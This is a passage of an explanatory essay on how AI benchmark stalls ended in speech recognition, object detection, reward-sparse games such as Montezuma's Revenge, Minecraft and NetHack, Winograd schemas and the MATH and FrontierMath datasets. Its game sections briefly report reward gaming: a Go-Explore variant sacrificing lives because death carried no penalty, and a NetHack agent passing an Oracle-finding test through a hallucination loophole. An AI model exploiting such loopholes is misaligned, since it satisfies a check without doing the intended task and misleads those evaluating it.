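|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| The same with ten neighbouring frames as input | 45.1 | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| The same with better training labels | 45.1 | 16.4% | 18.6% |
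| The same without its smallest weights | 15.2 | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, several passes | 102.4 | 17.1% | 18.6% |

With one hidden layer and no neighbouring frames, the network performed worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding the neighbouring frames lowered the error rate on the 2000 test by 3.6 points. Going from one hidden layer to seven lowered it by another 5.3 points with the same number of weights and the same data, so this gain came from depth rather than size.

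Much of the excitement about deep networks concerned a form of pretraining in which each layer first learned to model the data without labels. This pretraining improved results on Switchboard by less than one point. Hinton and colleagues report that training from random starting weights worked much better than researchers had expected, if the weights started at the right scale and there was plenty of labelled data. GPUs made training 10 to 100 times faster, but it was still a bottleneck.

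The 2011 drop from 27.4% to 18.5% is relative to a simple system with the same training data. A more elaborate system with Gaussian mixtures, shown in the last row of the table, had already reached 18.6% by using over six times as much speech, adapting to each speaker and making several passes over the recording. The network barely beat that score, so a chart of the best results would have shown little improvement at first. The result was important because a simpler system had matched the elaborate one using far less data, which left a lot of room for improvement.

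The same replacement helped less on some other tasks. It reduced errors by 23% on Google's voice input, but only by about 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on news broadcasts.

### Near the level of human transcribers

Over the next few years, the error rate on Switchboard fell to 8.0%, then 6.6%. In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports error rates of 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for the professionals on Switchboard, and 11.0% and 11.3% on CallHome. The system combined several kinds of neural network, and by then the language model used neural networks too.

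Little of this depended on new training speech. IBM's 2017 system learned from 262 hours of Switchboard, 15 hours of CallHome and 1,698 hours of Fisher, another collection of telephone calls. Switchboard and Fisher date from the 1990s and early 2000s, so nearly all of this speech was available during most of the stall. More data did help. The error rate of one of IBM's networks was 11.4% after training on 300 hours and 9.2% after training on 2,000, but even the 300-hour result was well ahead of any Gaussian mixture result in the table above. Speech recognition is therefore a counterexample to the idea that new datasets determine when breakthroughs happen.

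The network designs weren't new either. In *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2017) write that researchers had long known the basic structures, but that these had only recently become the best models for speech. They attribute their progress to careful engineering.

IBM disputed Microsoft's claim of human parity. Microsoft had included the test recordings in the weekly workload of a commercial transcription company without telling the transcribers. IBM hired three transcribers who knew about the experiment, and a fourth to check their work. IBM's transcribers listened to the recordings many times and could hear one speaker's whole side of a conversation, whereas Microsoft's got isolated snippets. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system was close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but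 far behind on CallHome, at 10.3%.

Human performance depends on how much care people take, so no single figure settles the dispute. Microsoft's system reached a 5.1% error rate in August 2017, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017). IBM's best human transcriber had the same error rate on Switchboard. But the test favours machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data. Saon and colleagues consider this overlap the test set's biggest problem.

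By 2022, the best published word error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). Careful human transcribers of similar recordings disagree on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, so the benchmark is probably close to saturation.

### Object detection before 2013

Object detection means finding the objects in a photograph and drawing a box around each one. The main benchmark around 2010 was PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 categories, such as cats, bicycles and sofas. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0% to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

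Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that performance on this benchmark "has plateaued in the last few years". They describe progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing systems or slightly varying successful methods. The popular deformable part model, which represents an object as a set of movable parts, scored 33.4% on the 2010 test set. The leading system when their paper came out scored 40.4%. This plateau lasted only two or three years, much less than those in Go and speech, and the people describing it were presenting the system that ended it. But the scores were too low for saturation to explain it.

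Most of these detectors relied on hand-designed features called SIFT and HOG. Both divide the image into small blocks and count how many edges in each block run in each direction. A learning algorithm then determined which combinations of counts indicated a cat or a bicycle, but the formulas for computing the counts were fixed.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

The alternative was a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so a filter that responds to a pattern will detect it anywhere in the image. Later layers combine simple patterns, such as edges, into more complex ones, such as faces. Convolutional networks were common in the 1990s but became less popular as researchers turned to support vector machines, a different learning method.

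They returned with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its annual competition provided 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Systems could make five guesses per test image, and an error meant that all five were wrong. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. On the 2010 test images, a variant had an error rate of 17.0%, while two earlier methods had rates of 25.7% and 28.2%.

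The competition was too young to have had a plateau of many years. The result became relevant to the plateau on PASCAL VOC when researchers at the competition's 2012 workshop argued over whether success at labelling whole images would carry over to detection. PASCAL VOC had far fewer labelled images, too few to train a large network.

### How R-CNN transferred the features

R-CNN, the detector that Girshick and colleagues built, gets around the shortage by learning from ImageNet first. It processes a photograph in four steps:

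1. An existing algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object of any kind.
2. The program stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, the size that the network accepts.
3. A convolutional network with AlexNet's design turns each region into 4,096 numbers, which serve as its features.
4. A separate classifier for each category scores these features, and the program discards boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

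The researchers first trained the network to label ImageNet photographs. They then replaced its final layer, which had one output per ImageNet category, with a layer for the 20 PASCAL categories plus background. They continued training the network on regions from PASCAL images, a step known as fine-tuning.

R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 test set, while an older system that used the same proposed regions but hand-designed features scored 35.1%. On the 2007 test set, the deformable part model scored 33.7%. Ablations on that set show how much of R-CNN's improvement came from ImageNet training alone and compare features from three layers of its network.

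| Source of the features | ImageNet training only | With fine-tuning on PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 44.2% | 47.3% |
| First layer after it | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Second layer after it | 44.7% | 54.2% |

Without fine-tuning, the best version beat the deformable part model by 12.5 points, even though only its final classifiers had been trained on PASCAL images. Fine-tuning added another 8 points. It helped the convolutional layer much less than the later ones. Girshick and colleagues saw this as a sign that the convolutional features were general enough to reuse, and that most of the gain came from learning new ways to combine them. A simple correction to the position of each box raised the score from 54.2% to 58.5%.

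All the networks in the table learned from ImageNet first, so the comparison doesn't show how well one trained on PASCAL alone would have done. Using a deep network was also not enough to end the plateau, because results depended heavily on how researchers applied it. At about the same time, another group used one to predict the positions of objects directly and scored 30.5% on the 2007 test set, below the deformable part model. Most entries in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest also used convolutional networks, but R-CNN reached 31.4% on that test, while the best earlier result was 24.3%.

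### A 1989 network with modern methods

LeCun and his colleagues published a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits in 1989. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it to find out how much inventions made since 1989 would have helped. The network has only 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

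Karpathy first reproduced the original method, then added modern techniques one after another while keeping the data fixed. After that, he tried a training set about seven times as large.

| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Rerun with the 1989 method | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Modern error measure for training | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Also a modern algorithm for adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 3.59% |
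| Also random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Also dropout and simpler artificial neurons | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 method with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the modern methods with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes individual examples harder to memorise. Karpathy credits dropout with most of the last gain on the original data, because the simpler neurons alone had made little difference.

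With the original data, the new methods together removed 61% of the errors, while adding more data without them removed 33%. Training with the new methods would have taken the 1989 workstation about 12 days instead of three, so researchers could have had most of this improvement at the time if they had known the methods. But the largest single gain came from shifting the images, which makes new training examples from old ones, so the distinction between methods and data isn't sharp here.

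After these changes, Karpathy's further ideas brought little improvement. He concluded that significant gains would probably have required a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer. Many later inventions only help in much larger networks.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from a later collection, and he had to guess some details of the 1989 method. He also judged every change on the same 2,007 test images, which may make the final results look slightly too good. The difference between 1.59% and 1.25% is about seven of those images.

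### Labelled images or graphics processors?

One reason to credit ImageNet's labelled images is that the method had changed little. Girshick and colleagues describe AlexNet as a large network trained on 1.2 million labelled images, with "a few twists" on LeCun's design. By their figures it had about 58 million weights, enough to memorise a small dataset instead of learning general features. R-CNN adds support because the features it learned from ImageNet raised scores on a dataset too small to produce them. More labelled examples also helped directly in ImageNet's detection task, where half of the categories had at most 55 examples in the initial training set. Fine-tuning on a larger set raised the score from 26.5% to 29.7%.

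But a larger dataset was of limited use to a system that couldn't learn its own features. The runner-up in 2012 could train on the same images as the winner and still had an error rate of 26.2%. In speech recognition, Gaussian mixtures and neural networks learned from the same 309 hours of speech, and the networks did far better.

Computing power is at least as strong a candidate. AlexNet had about 5,900 times as many weights as the 1989 network and 165 times as many training images. If the work per image grows in proportion to the number of weights, a single pass through ImageNet would have taken the 1989 workstation around 350 years, and training requires many passes. Even much later, GPUs determined which experiments were practical. One of IBM's speech networks from 2017 took two weeks to train on a single GPU. Based on the speed-ups that Hinton and colleagues report, the same run would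 have taken between five months and almost four years without a GPU. In Speech Technology's *IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate*, Michael Picheny of IBM also credits the combination of deep learning and GPUs.

It is less clear that training techniques ended the stalls. In Karpathy's rerun, they removed more than half of a small network's errors, and AlexNet used several of them, including dropout and the simpler neurons. In speech, however, the layer-by-layer pretraining that had seemed essential improved results by less than a point.

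The evidence best supports the explanation that large networks needed many labelled examples, fast hardware and training methods that worked at that size, all together. The last requirement to be met differed between the two fields. For telephone speech, the recordings were ready years before anyone could train deep networks on them. For object detection, researchers also had to wait for ImageNet. Once researchers had adopted these networks, extra computation improved scores again. When Girshick and colleagues replaced R-CNN's network with a 16-layer one that took about seven times as long to run, the score on the 2007 PASCAL test rose from 58.5% to 66.0%.

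## Games with rare rewards: one stall, several ways out

In speech and object recognition, every training example came with the right answer, but a program learning a game by reinforcement learning has only its score to learn from. In some games the score stays at zero until the player has made a long series of correct moves. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Minecraft and NetHack are three such games, and learning systems made little progress on them for years. Researchers have since found several ways to get past this problem, which differ greatly in how much help they give the system.

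### Why rare rewards stop learning

Reinforcement learning usually starts from random moves and can only reinforce those that happen to earn a reward. If a reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, a random player gets all 20 right about once in 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, the first success would take 35 years on average. More computing power hardly helps, because doubling the number of attempts lengthens the sequence a random player can find by only half a move.

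An intermediate goal greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. If the player can master the first ten moves before trying the next ten, each half takes about a million attempts, and the whole task takes about 35 minutes at the same speed. The table shows the average number of attempts for 20 moves, assuming the player masters each stage before starting the next.

| Options per move | All 20 moves at once | Two stages of ten | Four stages of five |
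|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 2,048 | 128 |
| 4 | 1.1 trillion | 2.1 million | 4,096 |
| 8 | 1.2 quintillion | 2.1 billion | 131,072 |

Real games are easier than this because many sequences of moves lead to the same reward. But the number of attempts needed still grows steeply with the distance to the reward, and most successful methods divide that distance into shorter stages.

### Montezuma's Revenge

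In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms, collecting keys and treasure while avoiding traps and enemies. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key. All this happens in the first of 24 rooms, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

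In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari games well from the screen image and the score. It usually chose the action its network rated highest and sometimes a random one. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 after 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play at normal speed. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). If DQN chose an action on every fourth frame, random play at the same rate would have earned only about a hundred rewards over those 200 million frames.

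One way out is to reward the program for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest version counts how often the program has seen each screen and pays a bonus that shrinks as the count rises. But almost every screen in a video game differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so the counts would nearly all be zero or one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) solves this with a pseudo-count, which also gives credit for similar screens. A model estimates the probability p of the current screen from those seen so far. After training on this screen once more, it gives a slightly higher probability p′. With real counts, a screen seen N times out of n would have p = N/n and p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these equations for N gives

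N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If the probability doubles from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen is nearly new. If it rises only from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10. This gives the program something to learn from, long before it reaches the key.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty with less computation. They trained one network to predict the output of another, whose weights were random and fixed. The prediction error is small on screens like those the first network has trained on and larger on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as the bonus. With this bonus, their program beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally finished the first level. They believed it was the first to beat that average without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

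*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* avoids most of the exploration by starting each practice game from a state in a recording of one successful human game. At first the program starts near the end, where a few correct moves earn a reward. Once it succeeds there, the starting point moves back a little. In the example with 20 moves and four options at each, the program would only have to find one new move at a time, which would take about four attempts, so about 80 attempts could replace 1.1 trillion. The method requires a human player and the ability to restart the game from any point.

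*Go-Explore* (2019) replaced the human player with a search. The novelty bonus for a place fades after a few visits, even if there is more to find beyond it, and the program may then lose the ability to return. Go-Explore keeps a list of the situations it has reached and the moves that led to each. It repeatedly picks one, restores the game to that point and explores from there with random moves, adding any new situations to the list. In a second phase, it trains a network on the best routes, much as the single-demonstration method does, so that the network can also play when the game varies at random.

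Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without knowledge of the game and 666,474 when the researchers gave it information specific to the game. The best run scored over 18 million, compared with the human record of 1.2 million cited in *First return, then explore* (2020). That later paper also describes a variant that learns to play its way back to a remembered situation instead of restoring it. Because losing a life carried no penalty, the variant began sacrificing lives to get past hazards faster. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the emulated game blocks the next level when that happens, so the researchers ended its games at the first death.

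These scores are not directly comparable because Burda and colleagues' program played every game from the beginning, while the single-demonstration method and the original Go-Explore could restart from saved positions during training. Restarting this way is easy in an emulator but impossible for most robots. Still, the novelty bonuses had already ended the stall without restarts, three years after DQN scored zero.

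### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a game about gathering materials and building things in a large world made of blocks. To mine a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then find and smelt iron for a third. Each step takes many actions, and the world is different in every new game.

Entrants in the 2019 MineRL contest had to write programs that could learn, with limited practice, to obtain a diamond. The organisers supplied recordings of human players, but no entry found a diamond. Two later systems succeeded in nearly opposite ways.

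OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) learned from about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so OpenAI first recorded the key presses and mouse movements of paid players. It used these recordings to train a network to infer actions from video, then used that network to label the online videos. A second network learned to imitate the labelled play, and reinforcement learning then improved it until it could make diamond tools.

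DreamerV3, released in 2023 and published in Nature in 2025, collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. It uses its own play to learn a model that predicts what happens after each action. It then practises mostly on sequences that this model generates, so it gets much more training from each hour in the game.

Human data and a better learning method were therefore substitutes here, much as in Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games its predecessor had used. OpenAI's system learned from videos which sequences of actions were worth trying, while DreamerV3 found them through its own experience. But the comparison doesn't show which approach is more efficient, because OpenAI's system had to use a mouse and keyboard as a person does, whereas DreamerV3 had ready-made crafting actions and could break blocks faster than normal. Both systems also received rewards for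 milestones on the way to a diamond, so neither faced the full difficulty of learning from a single distant reward.

By October 2026, AI agents could finish Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a Google DeepMind coding agent into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The MineDojo benchmark had listed this as a "moonshot" goal in 2022. The agents had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times. The run cost about $520 at list prices.

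The agents needed no rewards or practice games because the underlying model had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training text. They also had a much easier interface than OpenAI's system. The agents wrote short programs using a software library that gives the exact position of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock, and plans walking routes. The game ran on its Easy setting, and Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, so the agents' success rate is unknown.

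Much of the difficulty had moved to the end of the game, where the dragon fight took nearly 14 hours. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and the team then spent almost five hours destroying them. Other models can still get stuck much earlier. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test in which OpenAI's model got further than any other AI system but spent hours farming after an explosion.

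### NetHack

NetHack, first released in 1987, is harder still. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon that is different in every game, then carry it back to the top and through several more levels to an altar. Death is permanent, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a hand-written program called AutoAscend beat all the agents that had learned to play. Networks later trained on AutoAscend's games played better than those agents but still not as well as AutoAscend.

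The contest ranked entries by in-game score, which is a poor guide to progress because a program that only maximised its score would never finish the game. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* explains that programs can keep scoring points by killing monsters on the easy upper levels, while human players often avoid fights so that fewer dangerous monsters appear later.

The test setup also held some agents back. Many could not see the game's menus or their own inventory, so they could open a menu without knowing it and select something by accident. When the researchers made this information visible and simplified the choice of items, a program trained from scratch explored only modestly more of the dungeon, so the interface was probably not the main obstacle.

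Other researchers tried to provide more frequent rewards, which are easier to learn from. One team used a language model to judge which events looked like progress, then trained a reinforcement-learning agent on those judgements. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a test in which the agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent passed in 40% of games, far more than any earlier agent, but it had found a loophole. The test only checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. A hallucinating player in NetHack sees monsters as other creatures, so the agent could pass when a nearby monster looked like the Oracle.

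Language models could also play NetHack without any training on the game. BALROG, a set of game tests for such models, includes the *NetHack Learning Environment* and scores progress from 0% at the start to 100% for a win, based on how often human players who had reached the same dungeon level or experience level went on to win. OpenAI's o1-preview led the early results with 1.57%. It could presumably have explained many of NetHack's rules, but that was not enough for it to survive long.

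Later models got further, and the harness made a large difference. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested GPT-5 with two ways of acting. Using only the game's basic actions, it made 1.78% progress and reached dungeon level 1.5 on average. With skills, pieces of code that carry out many basic actions at once, it made 4.64% progress and reached level 5.7, still far from winning. The skills also cut the cost per game from about $50 to $6.

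*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns on a public server. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. In January, Kenny had expected a win to require a carefully hand-built harness, and had watched several models struggle with one. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness, including helper programs for tedious tasks and files for its notes. Kenny describes the setup as "open book, including the source", which suggests that the model could consult the game's source code.

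Hand-written bots had won NetHack twice before GPT-6 Astra did (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026, *Beating the frontier on NetHack*), although *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* says that no non-human player had ever won. In 2019, one bot won by predicting the game's random numbers. Ryan, Khan and Wilson also point out that the bots and GPT-6 Astra all had lucky games and relatively easy characters.

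Their company, Antithesis, sells software that searches for bugs in programs. In November 2026 they announced that the software could find a winning sequence of moves within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack games. This is an impressive search result, but the software can fail repeatedly in the same dungeon until something works, which makes it more like Go-Explore's first phase than like a player with one life in an unfamiliar dungeon.

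The NetHack stall has ended. General-purpose models went from under 2% progress to a complete win in about two years, but they do not yet play reliably. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), six models played ten new games per round and revised their own notes and tools between rounds. After 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 had raised its average score from about 2,000 to 6,000 with no change to its weights. The other five models stayed below 2,000, and two got worse. GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the six, has won one of its three attempts.

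No ablation separates the causes of GPT-6 Astra's win. The model wrote the harness, so the two improved together, and the open-book setup may also have helped. Kenny's failed attempts in January suggest that a good harness was not enough for weaker models. Prior knowledge of the game was not enough either, since earlier models also had much of it. But it let GPT-6 Astra skip most of the blind exploration at which DQN failed. That advantage would be smaller in unfamiliar games, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which also don't tell the player the goal.

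## Language and mathematics questions: how far larger models went by themselves

GPT-6 Astra's prior knowledge of NetHack came from text. Language models tend to learn more from text as they grow, and they grew quickly, from the 1.5 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to the 540 billion of Google's PaLM in 2022. If scale alone ends stalls, this growth should have ended the stalls on language and mathematics questions. The Winograd Schema Challenge and the MATH dataset are good tests of that claim because researchers have tried models of very different sizes on both.

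### Winograd schemas

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing AI systems on ambiguous pronouns. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. People hardly notice the ambiguity, but Levesque expected a program to need common sense to resolve it. Researchers call such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first one.

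The examiners pick one sentence of each pair at random and ask which of two nouns the pronoun refers to. A program that guesses is right half the time. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun does no better, because it gives the same answer for both sentences and that answer is right for only one.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that no system did much better than guessing in a 2016 contest. In 2018, a program got 57.1% of the original 285 questions right. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes this as the first better-than-chance result. Guessing would score that well about 1% of the time. Also in 2018, systems built on Google's pretrained model BERT did no better on a version of the test than always giving the most common answer.

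Scores then rose quickly. In May 2019, the graduate student Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on 273 of the questions with a pretrained model, and in November another team reached 90.1%. The researcher Ed Hovy had predicted in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

### Common sense or statistical cues?

Levesque's rules excluded sentences that a program could solve from word associations. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast breaks this rule, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Picking one sentence of each pair at random doesn't help, because the association changes with the last word. Kocijan and colleagues admit that the rule was hard to enforce, partly because nobody had specified which body of text to check.

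The team behind the 90.1% result also built a harder test, WinoGrande, to deal with this problem. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), they paid online workers to write about 44,000 examples. They then trained groups of simple classifiers on the numbers that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, computes for each sentence. Sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right were candidates for removal. After many rounds of this filtering, 12,282 sentences remained.

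*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that the best model of 2019 scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, while people scored 94%. The 11-point drop from the original questions could mean that statistical cues had inflated the earlier score. But the filter relied on RoBERTa, the same model that had scored 90.1%, so it may have kept the sentences that were hard for RoBERTa. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped create the original challenge, conclude that a program can solve Winograd schemas without common sense.

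### Fine-tuning or size?

RoBERTa reached 90.1% without a larger network. It has the same design as BERT and about as many weights as BERT's larger version, but its developers trained it for longer and on more text. The WinoGrande team then fine-tuned it on thousands of their own sentences.

On WinoGrande, Meta's later Llama 2 scored 69.2% with 7 billion weights and 80.2% with 70 billion, without any special training for the task. The fine-tuned RoBERTa had almost matched the larger model's score with about a third of a billion weights. Fine-tuning on the right sentences therefore helped about as much as a 200-fold increase in size, though this comparison is rough because the models also differ in design and the later scores come from a different part of the dataset. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023 after seeing only a few examples, so larger models could eventually do without the fine-tuning,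 but this took years longer.

### MATH and the case against larger models

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. A system has to produce the exact final answer, so guessing rarely works. The first models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Given an hour for a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who didn't like mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

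Making the models larger hardly helped. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion weights and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a score of 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, or about 10³⁵ weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same figure, call it impractical, and conclude that large improvements would require new algorithms.

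One of their experiments already suggested a way to raise scores without larger models. They assembled 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises, most of them synthetic, and trained models on these before fine-tuning them on MATH. The smallest GPT-2 scored 5.4% this way, while a version of GPT-3 that had about 130 times as many weights (13 billion) but had not been trained on the exercises scored 5.2%.

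Writing out a full solution before giving an answer lowered scores at first. The largest GPT-2's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that mistakes early in a solution led to mistakes in the rest.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

In June 2022, Google presented Minerva, which scored 50.3%. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, list 6.9% as the best published result before it. They started from PaLM, which Google had already trained on general text, and changed two things:

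- They trained it further on web pages containing mathematics and on scientific papers, 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) in all. They cleaned the web pages in a way that kept the formulas intact.
- They had it write many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, a method known as majority voting.

They did this with PaLM models of three sizes, so the effects of size, text and voting are visible separately.

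| Weights | PaLM | With mathematical text (Minerva) | Also with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Without the mathematical text, going from 8 billion to 540 billion weights added only 7.3 points, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would have required a model around 50 million times larger than PaLM. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so training on the mathematical text raised the score more than a 60-fold increase in size did.

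Increasing model size helped much more once the models had trained on that text. The same increase from 8 billion to 540 billion weights then added 19.5 points, or 24.9 with voting. These figures may understate the benefit of size, because the largest Minerva trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new data mix, while the smallest trained on 164 billion. Making PaLM larger without that text would have barely raised its score, and a small model trained on the text would still have scored far below 50%.

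Majority voting added between 11 and 17 points. It works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer turns up in more than 10%, the right answer will usually win the vote. Voting used 64 solutions per problem for the largest model and 256 for the smaller ones, so this gain came from test-time computation.

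The table doesn't show how much writing out the steps helped, because all the models saw four solved problems first and wrote their solutions in the same style. The steps can't have been enough by themselves, since PaLM scored only 8.8% with them. They probably mattered more in combination with voting, which only helps if the model can reach its answer in different ways.

Voting also left many correct solutions unused. The 62-billion-weight Minerva reached the right answer in at least one of its 256 solutions for 84.5% of the problems, but voting selected the right answer for only 43.4%. Some of the solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that, excluding these, Minerva still produced a correct solution for more than 68% of the problems. A verifier that could pick out these solutions could have raised the score by about 25 points with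 no change to the model. Minerva had no automatic way to check its reasoning, unlike systems that write machine-checked proofs.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers searched their mathematical web pages for 100 problems that the model had solved with the most agreement and found none of them. Changing the wording or numbers of 20 solved problems also did not consistently affect accuracy.

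Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that larger models alone would not solve MATH, but the new methods were simpler than their call for algorithmic breakthroughs suggests. The best score was 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, had commissioned forecasts of the best score as of 30 June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7%, according to the blog post *AI's bewildering rate of change*. They did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. The actual gain over the first record was more than seven times the predicted gain.

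In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt writes that the result was in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and other experts had also underestimated progress. One forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, blamed part of the error on software that limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But the forecaster thought 50.3% would very likely have been above their 95th percentile even without that limit.

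The size of the miss depended heavily on the date, because Minerva came out in the same month as the deadline. A month earlier, the best published score was still 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. But AI could already do better than the published scores showed. OpenAI's davinci-002, a general model that anyone could use, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it.

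### FrontierMath: a hard benchmark that never stalled

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, some of which could take a specialist several days. A program can check each answer, which is usually a large number or a complicated expression, so guessing is nearly useless.

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 6.3% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. The record then rose every few months.

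| Date | System | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| June 2026 (revised test) | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% |
| September 2026 (revised test) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last score corresponds to 40 of 41 private problems. Few people expected this. At one point, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at 4%.

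Part of the jump between March and June 2026 may have come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones. If the old version marked correct answers to all 19 as wrong, a perfect system could not have scored above 62% on it. In November 2025, Epoch AI had also raised the token limit per problem tenfold because models were increasingly running out, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

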